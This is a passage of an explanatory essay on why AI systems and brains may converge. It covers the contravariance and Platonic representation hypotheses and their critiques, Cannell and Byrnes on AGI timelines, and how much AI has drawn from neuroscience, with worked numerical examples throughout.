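Yamins and Nayebi prove that in such networks, the share of A's units with an exact counterpart in B is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of them that a network of this design needs to solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task can't be done with fewer than 700, at least 70% of the units must match. Harder tasks have a higher m, so m can also be used to measure difficulty.

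The m/d result assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. The "zippering" theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer. It shows that the units one layer earlier must then match, which forces a match in the layer before that, and so on towards the input. The theorem holds for minimal networks, roughly those without redundant units, except for very rare combinations of weights.

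Real networks agree only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also give a version with errors:

share of matching units ≥ 1 − e²L₁²L₂²… / ((1 − θ)²d)

Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is how closely two units have to match, and each L limits how much the error can grow from one layer to the one before it. If d is 1,000, e is 0.05, θ is 0.9 and every L is 2, at least 74% of the units must match five layers back. Ten layers back, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated L for any real type of network, so it isn't clear how much the theorem guarantees in practice.

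Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergent evolution is "probably inevitable", but this depends on assumptions that may not hold for brains. The theorems apply to networks with similar stacks of layers, though the number of layers can differ. An extension to transformers covers the units inside the attention and feed-forward parts, but not the stream of activity that connects the layers. The conclusion also requires brains to be minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy, but a brain may need spare neurons to cope with noise and damage.

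Experiments with artificial networks give the principle some support. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks several times from different starting weights. On harder tasks, the networks' activity became more similar across runs, while their weights became more different. Vision networks trained only on simple tasks lacked the brain-like order of layers. The survey of 11,000 navigation networks is also consistent with the principle. Most of the networks did path integration without grid cells, so that task alone seems to allow many solutions.

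The principle applies only if the brain and the network have the same task. This might explain why the fit to IT stopped improving as networks became better at naming photographs. Monkeys did not evolve to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so beyond some point higher accuracy may mean that the network is solving a different problem from the brain.

The theorems also cover only representations, not how a network learned them, so they can't explain why TD learning resembles dopamine signals or show whether the cortex uses anything like backpropagation. The dopamine resemblance might have a looser explanation, which is that there are few good ways to learn from delayed rewards. There are at least two, though, because ANCCR, the rival theory of dopamine, describes a different way to do a similar job.

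### Shared structure in the world

Two systems with different tasks might become similar because they learn about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog runs on the beach" are like two shadows of one event, and a network that learns enough from either images or text should come to represent the event.

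Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more competent ones had representations more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the former pictures from Wikipedia and the latter the captions. For each picture and its caption, they listed the nearest neighbours in each model and measured how much the lists overlapped. If two lists of ten have two items in common, the score is 0.2. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

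Their explanation relies partly on the contravariance principle, since a network that has to do more tasks has fewer possible solutions. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish the two ideas. They expect two solutions to the same task to be very similar, and solutions to different tasks in the same world to be only somewhat similar, though more so than one might guess.

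Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the reported trend comes from how similarity is measured. Wider networks have more dimensions, which can raise scores on some measures by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best score. Suppose scores for unrelated layers vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. A 12-layer and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs of layers, so if the scores were independent, the best would still average about 0.14.

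To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. They took the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded and used it as the new zero:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

When τ is 0.3, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.4 to 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it greatly weakened the trend for measures of overall geometry. The correlation between one of these measures and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are.

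*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether models agree in any detail even on an item's nearest neighbours. Earlier tests had used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours were the closest 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, two models may both match a car to the only other car. With millions of pairs, the vision model may match it to a car in the same pose and the language model to a caption about the same make. When the collection grew to 15 million pairs, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, did not show this drop.

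An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the level expected by chance, which is less than one in a million. The models do share something, but it seems to be mostly broad categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations, and that two models can share statistics without having recovered reality. Whether the hypothesis holds may also depend on the type of network. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that networks that learn to predict an environment do converge, but within limits set by their architecture.

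Huh and colleagues mention similarity to brains as further support. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this testable by predicting that, if brains share the ideal representation, whatever brings models closer to it should also make them more brain-like. The results so far are mixed. Training usually improves brain scores, but increasing model size does not reliably improve them for the language network, and greater accuracy no longer improves the fit to IT.

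In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis with networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They gave 14 such networks from five families recordings of six people watching *The Big Bang Theory*. They measured each network's ability by how well its representations predicted standard features of the EEG signal, such as its power in different frequency bands.

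Networks that scored higher on this measure agreed more with networks from other families, both on neighbours and on overall geometry. Larger networks did not consistently agree more. The higher-scoring networks also agreed more with language models on overall geometry, but not consistently with vision models, and neighbour overlap showed no consistent trend for either. Gröger and colleagues found roughly the reverse for pictures and captions, where the trend remained for neighbours and weakened for geometry.

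Waehner and colleagues used a stricter control than shuffling. Brain activity and television scenes both change gradually, so two recordings can seem related just because both are smooth. They therefore shifted one recording in time, which keeps the smoothness but breaks the link between the two. In one comparison with a vision model, the raw overlap grew with the size of the EEG network, but so did the overlap after shifting, so the apparent effect of size was not evidence of convergence.

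The study is small, and its results support the Platonic hypothesis less strongly than its title suggests. Networks trained on EEG might resemble one another because EEG signals have a common structure, regardless of what the brain represents. The link with language models is more relevant, but it appeared on only one of the two measures.

### Different senses, bodies and tasks

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but it can't see red. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system's representations similarly depend on constraints such as its senses, body, goals and energy supply. For a network, the constraints are its architecture, training data and objective. Two systems' representations should be similar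 where their constraints overlap and different where they don't.

The main disagreement with the Platonic hypothesis is about the differences between systems. If every system is heading towards one best representation, differences should mostly be errors that shrink as systems improve. Bosch and colleagues argue that many differences are useful and follow a pattern. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light-sensitive cell, while people have three. Learning to read seems to create a specialised area in the human visual cortex. Networks often recognise objects by texture, where people rely more on shape.

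They also suggest that networks may instead resemble human brains because researchers have compared people only with networks whose data and design reflect a human *Umwelt*. People took the photographs that vision models learn from, named the categories and wrote the text for language models, and many architectures borrow from human vision. The DINOv3 experiments only partly support this explanation. Training on everyday photographs produced the best match with the human brain, but training on satellite and cell images also improved the match.

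Differences between species are weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than they seem, because Huh and colleagues make their claim about systems with a lot of data and capacity, and a bee has neither. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would still not see as people do, which is plausible but untested. The two sides also partly agree. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that senses that pick up different information may never lead to identical representations, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, such as those of solid obstacles.

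The *Umwelt* hypothesis has its own weakness. Any two systems share some constraints and differ in others, so almost any degree of similarity could fit the hypothesis unless researchers say in advance which constraints matter. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) propose one such constraint, the need to keep predicting well when circumstances change. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them does well until it sees a cow on a beach. Handling each such exception takes resources, and in a varied enough world, representing the cow itself takes fewer. Dittrich and Kinne think that brains and networks converge because both face this constraint with limited resources.

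### Flexible measures and missing failures

Some of the resemblance may also come from how researchers look for it. A fitted linear map has thousands of adjustable weights, which can hide differences between a network and a brain. Bosch and colleagues point out that averaging over a whole brain area can also hide differences, because two models may reach the same average by explaining different parts of the activity. Choosing the best layer raises the similarity score too, and Gröger and colleagues note that studies of brains and networks commonly do this.

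A flexible map can't explain all of the resemblance. Yamins and Nayebi point out that it would not by itself make early layers match early visual areas and later layers match later ones. DINOv3 did not show that order before training, although the researchers used the same kind of map. The edge detectors in AlexNet are visible in the filters themselves, and the dopamine results come from the firing of single cells, so neither depends on a fitted map.

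Selective reporting is harder to rule out. Researchers write papers about methods that resemble the brain, but a paper reporting that a method resembles nothing in the brain would probably be hard to publish. Nobody seems to have counted the failed comparisons. Suppose researchers informally compare each of 20 machine-learning methods with each of 20 brain mechanisms, and an unrelated pair has a 1% chance of looking alike. About four of the 400 pairs would then look alike by chance.

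Well-known mismatches with the brain include the shared filter weights of convolutional networks and momentum in gradient descent. A fair test of convergence would include such methods alongside those that resemble brain mechanisms.

Selection is a particular concern for attention, which researchers have linked to Hopfield networks, the cerebellum, the hippocampus and astrocytes. Almost any memory that can be searched by content has to compare a cue with stored items, so attention's resemblance to several models of memory isn't surprising. The resemblance could mean there are few good ways to build such a memory, as the contravariance principle suggests, or only that the description is broad enough to fit many mechanisms.

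### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations can all be partly right, and different ones may apply to different cases. They do make different predictions for some experiments:

| Experiment | Few solutions to hard tasks | Shared structure in the world | *Umwelt* | Measurement and selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a network's task harder without changing its images | Better match if the brain has the same task, even for single units | Better match | Better match only if the animal faces similar demands | Little change after correcting the measure |
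| Train large networks on another species' senses, such as a bat's echoes | Match with human brains only where the tasks are the same | Match with human brains grows as the networks improve | Closer match with bats than with people | No reliable pattern |
| Choose methods and brain areas at random and publish every result | Matches mostly for hard tasks | Matches mostly for capable networks | Matches where constraints overlap | Few matches |

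Bosch and colleagues propose a broader version of the second experiment, in which researchers would train networks on much more varied data, objectives and architectures, then see which networks group with which species. It would count against the *Umwelt* hypothesis if even very unusual networks came to resemble human brains as they improved. Separate groups that stayed apart as the networks got larger would count against the Platonic hypothesis.

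Dittrich and Kinne suggest keeping the data and architecture fixed and varying only which changes a network must handle, for example altering the lighting or background of its training pictures. If shared data, tasks and wiring are enough to explain the resemblance, accuracy on ordinary pictures should account for most of the differences in brain scores. If Dittrich and Kinne are right, networks trained on the changes an animal encounters should match its brain better than equally accurate networks that were not.

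## Whether neuroscience holds back brain-like AI

The argument that brain-like AI doesn't have to wait for neuroscience has four steps:

1. Only a few practical designs can learn, plan and reason as well as a brain does.
2. The brain uses one of these designs.
3. Engineers keep whatever works, so they tend to arrive at the same designs.
4. They have already found several pieces of the brain's design this way, so they will find the missing pieces without waiting for neuroscience.

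Research on convergence gives the first three steps some support for particular tasks, such as recognising objects, but not for intelligence as a whole. The fourth step is a prediction that could be wrong even if the others are true, for example because the remaining pieces are harder to find.

### Whether intelligence has one best algorithm

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to defending the whole argument. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he proposed that people learn nearly all their mental abilities with one general-purpose system, and that evolution supplied the learning machinery, the reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits. His evidence includes an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part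 developed edge detectors and gave the ferrets a form of sight, though not quite as good as normal. If one system can learn both to see and to hear, engineers may only need to find that system, not a separate circuit for every ability.

A reader objected that brain regions specialise in much the same way in almost everyone, and that many mammals can do complex things at birth. They also complained that whenever a technique becomes popular in AI, someone claims the brain works that way. Cannell replied that the rewiring experiments disprove complex innate circuits, at least in the cortex.

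Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. He argued that evolution has pushed brains to the limits of efficient computation, so chips and algorithms become more brain-like as they improve. In his view, deep learning has advanced largely by reverse engineering the brain "directly or accidentally". He also wrote that networks generally match the brain better as they get larger and more capable, but later results for the inferior temporal cortex and the language network don't support this.

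Cannell thinks AGI won't have to wait for neuroscience, because researchers already have more good ideas than they can test and progress therefore depends mainly on hardware. He doesn't say that neuroscience is useless.

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, also thinks there may be one natural, practical way to build AGI. He compares it to the fast Fourier transform, a method for breaking a signal into waves of different frequencies. For 1,024 measurements, it takes roughly 10,000 steps, while the direct method takes about a million. Carl Friedrich Gauss found the method around 1805, and James Cooley and John Tukey rediscovered it in 1965. Byrnes suggests that engineers may have reinvented some of the brain's methods in the same way, including TD learning and self-supervised learning, though he acknowledges that such examples are controversial.

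The comparison shows only that a problem can have a single best algorithm. Computing a Fourier transform is an exactly defined problem, but intelligence isn't. Even exactly defined problems can have several good solutions. Merge sort and heapsort both sort n items in about n log n steps, but they work differently. Byrnes similarly objects to Cannell that even if brains are close to the physical limits of efficiency, a very different algorithm might get equally close.

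Byrnes also applies the idea only to the learning algorithm, not to what a system ends up knowing or wanting. He believes researchers with broadly brain-like designs will probably succeed, while others will fail or gradually move towards such designs. He declines to argue for this publicly because he considers the details dangerous to share, which may be responsible but leaves readers with little to assess.

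### How long the missing ideas might take

In 2022 Cannell and Byrnes agreed that existing chips and data centres were probably enough for AGI and that the algorithms were still missing. They disagreed about how quickly people would find them. Cannell gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032, because he expected the ideas to follow once many groups had enough computing power to test them. Byrnes guessed that the ideas would take 5 to 30 years and that getting them to work would take another 5 to 10, which puts AGI between about 2032 and 2062.

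Byrnes doubts that ideas come so easily. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for updating many connected probabilities, in 1982. Byrnes doesn't see why someone couldn't have published it in 1962 or even 1922, since a lack of computing power doesn't seem to explain the delay. He therefore wouldn't be surprised by a gap of 10 or 20 years between having enough hardware for AGI and building it.

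He is even less certain about neuroscience. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, which he last revised in January 2026, he says that understanding the brain's main learning systems well enough for AGI might take 5, 20 or 100 years. He objects mainly to people who are sure it will take centuries. In his view, more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out useless and becomes useful through learning, so engineers would only have to copy the learning algorithm, which is much simpler than what it learns. Gradient descent, for example, fits on one line but can train a network with billions of weights.

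*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, also by Byrnes, gives the example of a group of about 30 neurons in crustaceans that produces a rhythm to drive the stomach. After decades of work, neuroscientists still can't fully explain how it does this, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Engineers therefore don't need a complete explanation of the brain, but they need to know what a circuit is for, which is much clearer for the stomach circuit than for most of the cortex.

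### What each field took from the other

The fourth step relies on the claim that engineers made their discoveries without much help from neuroscience. Researchers disagree about how accurate that claim is.

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argued that neuroscience had shaped much of modern AI, often without acknowledgement. They accepted something close to the first step of the argument but drew the opposite conclusion. If very few of a vast number of possible designs work, engineers should study the one working example they have. When few designs work, two successful searches are more likely to find the same one, but each search is also harder.

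One of their examples is experience replay, which DeepMind used in DQN, its network for playing Atari games. DQN stored some of its past moves and learned from them again later, so that it didn't learn only from the latest part of a game. Hassabis and colleagues say this was directly inspired by theories of how the hippocampus replays memories to the rest of the cortex. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to use the method, but Long-Ji Lin had already used it in reinforcement learning in 1992, before the best-known paper on that theory appeared in 1995.

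In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) went further and called for large investments in research that combines the two fields. The 27 signatories included prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The preprint calls neuroscience an "important" driver of progress in AI, and the published version, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), changed "important" to "essential".

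Some of their history is questionable. They trace reinforcement learning partly to research on neural activity, but the paper they cite, by Schultz, Dayan and Montague in 1997, came after TD learning.

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas had flowed mostly from engineering to neuroscience. Neuroscientists describe the brain using information theory, Fourier analysis and statistical physics, none of which came from studying neurons. Gershman argues that brain data alone don't reveal the principles behind them, and that researchers need a theory before they can tell which details matter.

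He re-examined two of the standard examples of inspiration. Convolutional networks share filters across the image, which treats the cells in a layer as identical. Hubel and Wiesel's own recordings contradicted this. The simple cells they found differed in shape, and the part of the visual field that each responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Engineers took the general plan from the brain and improved it by ignoring this evidence, because sharing filters greatly reduces the number of weights. A shared 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights, while a separate filter for each of 28 × 28 positions would need 19,600.

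The other example is TD learning. Sutton and Barto published a major paper on animal conditioning in 1981 and a chapter on it in 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used TD learning. In between, they worked out what problem a reward learner has to solve. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto would have arrived at the algorithm by 1981.

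This shows that the data weren't enough, but they may still have mattered. Sutton and Barto might not have worked on that problem, or might have solved it later, if they hadn't been trying to explain how animals learn. Gershman's history is good evidence against the claim that AI progresses by copying the brain, but weaker evidence that AI would have progressed as fast without neuroscience.

AI's influence on neuroscience is easier to document. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020), Botvinick, Wang and colleagues wrote that powerful AI was defining new research directions in neuroscience. Matthew Botvinick also worked on the 2017 paper, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two claims.

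### Found pieces and missing pieces

Researchers can recognise a match between an AI method and a brain mechanism only after neuroscientists have described the mechanism. Engineers used TD learning for years before anyone connected it with dopamine, and until then nobody could have counted it as a match. The known matches are therefore a biased sample. Current AI may contain other brain mechanisms that neuroscientists haven't discovered yet, which would support the argument that engineers can find them without neuroscience. But mechanisms that are hard for neuroscientists to find may also be hard for engineers to find, and none of those are in the sample.

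Past success also says less about the remaining pieces than it seems to. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose neuroscientists understand ten mechanisms that a brain-like AI needs, and engineers found six of them independently. Suppose it also needs four mechanisms that nobody understands yet. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts:

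(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the first new mechanism, the chance is 7/12, or 58%. If engineers find it, the chance for the next one rises to 8/13, then 9/14 and 10/15. Multiplying all four gives about 15%. The table shows how the result changes with a better record:

| Found so far | Chance of finding the next one | Chance of finding the next four |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 58% | 15% |
| 9 of 10 | 83% | 52% |
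| 10 of 10 | 92% | 73% |

Even a perfect record leaves a substantial chance that engineers will miss at least one mechanism. Their chance of finding them all could be lower than the record suggests if they found the easiest ones first. It could also be higher, because they may still find later what they haven't found yet. They might also find a substitute that does the same job, which could make the AI just as capable but less like a brain.

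### Limits that computers don't share

The brain's design may not be the best for a computer, even if it is the best for a brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that AI has been moving away from neuroscience and will continue to do so. Its main example is the transformer, which has none of the feedback loops common in the brain and uses position encodings instead of following words through time. Attention also multiplies two sets of activity, which would be awkward for neurons. On this view, AI doesn't need neuroscience because intelligence has more than one good design. This supports the argument's conclusion about capable AI but contradicts its first step, and it gives no reason to expect capable AI to be brain-like.

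Cannell's account of hardware also creates a problem for the third step. He estimates that a graphics processor in 2022 could do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes from memory. Engineers therefore favoured methods that use each number about a thousand times after fetching it. Convolutional networks do this by applying the same weights all over an image, and transformers do it by processing many words at once. The brain stores its connections where it uses them, so it doesn't have this bottleneck.

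Cannell expected future chips to work more like the brain, and algorithms to become more brain-like as a result. But he and Byrnes both expected the first AGI to run on ordinary chips. In that case, engineers would look for methods that suit those chips rather than neurons.

Pattern separation may be an example of a biological workaround. In the cerebellum and several other places, granule cells seem to mix their inputs in partly random, fixed ways before a later layer learns from the result. Byrnes points out that an engineer would normally let both layers learn. The brain may use a fixed layer because neurons can't easily send errors back through several layers. Engineers can use backpropagation, so they have little reason to look for this solution.

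Energy use is the clearest difference. Zador and colleagues wrote that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, nearly 300 times less than GPT-3's training. Neuroscience may well help engineers reduce this gap, but they don't have to close it. Byrnes estimates that a computer could be about 10,000 times less efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. Such a computer would use 200 kilowatts, which costs about $14 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

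### Innate drives

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that steer the learning. The steering parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, produce innate drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. These drives depend on a species' history. For example, a mouse's brainstem reacts when a dark shape expands in the upper part of the mouse's view, a crude way to detect an approaching bird. An engineer who wants a system to write software has no reason to invent such a reaction.

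Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how complicated human drives are. Cannell thinks most of them develop from a few general ones, especially drives to gain information and keep options open. In his view, a child learns to seek status because other people's opinions affect what the child can do. Byrnes thinks evolution built in a larger set, including a drive for status. He argues that babies and animals often can't work out which actions will keep their options open, so evolution had to give them simpler cues. Cannell accepted Byrnes's estimate that a full description of human drives might take thousands of lines of code, which narrows their disagreement.

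If Cannell is right, engineers searching for capable AI might find most human drives along the way, because gaining information and keeping options open are useful for many goals. On Byrnes's view, they could find the cortex's learning algorithm and still produce a machine that has no human drives. Byrnes doesn't think AGI needs human social instincts, but he thinks understanding them would help people build AGI that shares human values. Neuroscience could matter for this purpose even if engineers can do everything else without it.

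Some drives may also make a brain more capable. Byrnes suggests that signals from outside the cortex draw a baby's attention to human speech, which would make language easier to learn. Adam Marblestone has argued that the brain's training objectives may have been the most important thing to evolve. If so, an AI that copied only the cortex's learning algorithm might learn slowly.

### Learning from little data

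People seem to learn from far less data than AI does. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 10 trillion would be 50,000 times as many. Patel thinks AI has improved mainly through more and better data, with little clear progress in how efficiently it learns.

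One possible solution is to use larger networks, which learn more from each token. Patel argues that this can't close the gap, using a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. In the study, α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When engineers divide a fixed amount of computing between N and D to minimize L, the part of the error that depends on N is about 0.82 times the part that depends on D. An infinitely large network would remove the part that depends on N, so the part that depends on D could be 1.82 times as large without changing the total error. The network would then need about 8.5 times less data, a tiny reduction compared with 50,000. But the formula describes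 one family of networks trained in one way, so it doesn't rule out a different method doing better.

Another reply is that people don't start from nothing. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but after 16 years of seeing and moving around. When experimenters change a problem so that familiar knowledge no longer helps, people don't learn it as well. Programmers have also built concepts of objects, agents and goals into a system, which then learned simple video games almost as efficiently as people do. These results suggest that much of the human advantage comes from prior knowledge, but they don't explain how a machine could acquire that knowledge from as little experience as a child has.

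Evolution could have provided some of it. However, the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which take up less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain the equivalent of a large network's trained weights. It could still specify a good learning algorithm and good objectives, which might be what AI is missing.

In 2026, robots still learned far less efficiently than people. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations hadn't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. Inefficient learning matters less for office work, because a company can train a model once at great cost and then use it in billions of conversations.

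### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning means learning new things one after another without losing the old ones, which is difficult for networks trained with backpropagation. Hassabis and colleagues describe a partial solution called elastic weight consolidation, which resembles a theory that the brain protects important synapses from change. It adds a penalty to the error on a new task:

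total error = error on new task + ½ Σ kᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, and kᵢ is larger for weights that mattered more to that task. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward wᵢ*. Suppose a weight was 2 after the old task, and the error on the new task is ½(w − 4)². If k is 0.1, the weight moves to about 3.8, close to 4, the best value for the new task. If k is 9, it moves only to 2.2.

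In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that neither continual learning nor any related method came close to the flexibility of most animals. Developers of language models mostly avoid the problem by keeping a model's weights fixed while people use it and supplying new information in its input. Researchers still disagree about whether longer inputs and stored notes can fully replace lasting changes to the weights. If longer inputs and notes are enough, engineers won't need the brain's solution, though their systems will be less brain-like.

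### Necessary and rate-limiting

Even if the four-step argument succeeds, it shows only that neuroscience isn't necessary. Neuroscience could still affect how soon brain-like AI arrives. A step in a process is rate-limiting if it is the slowest necessary one. Finding a missing algorithm might be such a step, and neuroscience is one of two ways to complete it. If H is the time until the hardware is ready, S is the time engineers would need to find the algorithm by themselves, and B is the time needed to find it in the brain and copy it, then

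time until the AI works = max(H, min(S, B))

The table shows some invented examples, in years:

| | Hardware (H) | Engineers alone (S) | Through the brain (B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Faster neuroscience | 5 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Faster neuroscience, slower hardware | 15 | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| Faster engineering search | 5 | 7 | 12 | 7 |

In the first row, engineers would eventually succeed without neuroscience, but faster neuroscience would get them there four years sooner. In the last row, neuroscience makes no difference. Cannell's view is closest to the last row, because he expects engineers to find the ideas quickly once many groups have enough computing power. Byrnes doubts that the ideas are so easy to find, which fits the first two rows better. If several pieces are missing, brain-like AI has to wait for the one that takes longest, so neuroscience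 could matter for one piece and not for the rest.

In image recognition, borrowing from neuroscience was useful but not necessary. Convolutional networks took their wiring plan from neuroscience, which helped them match the visual cortex with less training, but vision transformers eventually matched it about as well without most of that plan.

Neuroscience can also suggest where to look for new methods without providing a full explanation. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* describes a 2024 proposal prompted by an article on why adults can't remember early childhood. It suggests training a very large network with unusually big and noisy steps. The network would perform badly and remember little for most of its training, then settle on a solution that works well in new situations. The idea remains speculative.

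Brain research can also help engineers choose between methods they already have. Hassabis and colleagues argue that if a method works poorly in AI but is central to the brain, it probably deserves more effort. Gershman is more sceptical about the brain as a source of inspiration, but he thinks that finding an engineering method in the brain is a good sign that the method is on the right track, at least for human-like intelligence. Byrnes expects engineers to take some details from neuroscience, such as how the roughly 180 areas of the cortex differ. It is hard to know which details to copy, and Zador and colleagues call this the greatest challenge for their programme.

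### AI-assisted research

By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the engineering search. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (September 2026) said its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. If such systems speed up engineering more than neuroscience, engineers become more likely to find the missing pieces first. Neuroscientists can use AI too, but they still have to train animals and record from them.

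Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful OpenAI tasks lasting four to eight hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) described a study in which AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

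Finding a new learning algorithm is closer to open-ended research than to a well-defined task. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of learning from little data. He leaves open whether systems that can't learn from little data can discover how to build ones that can.
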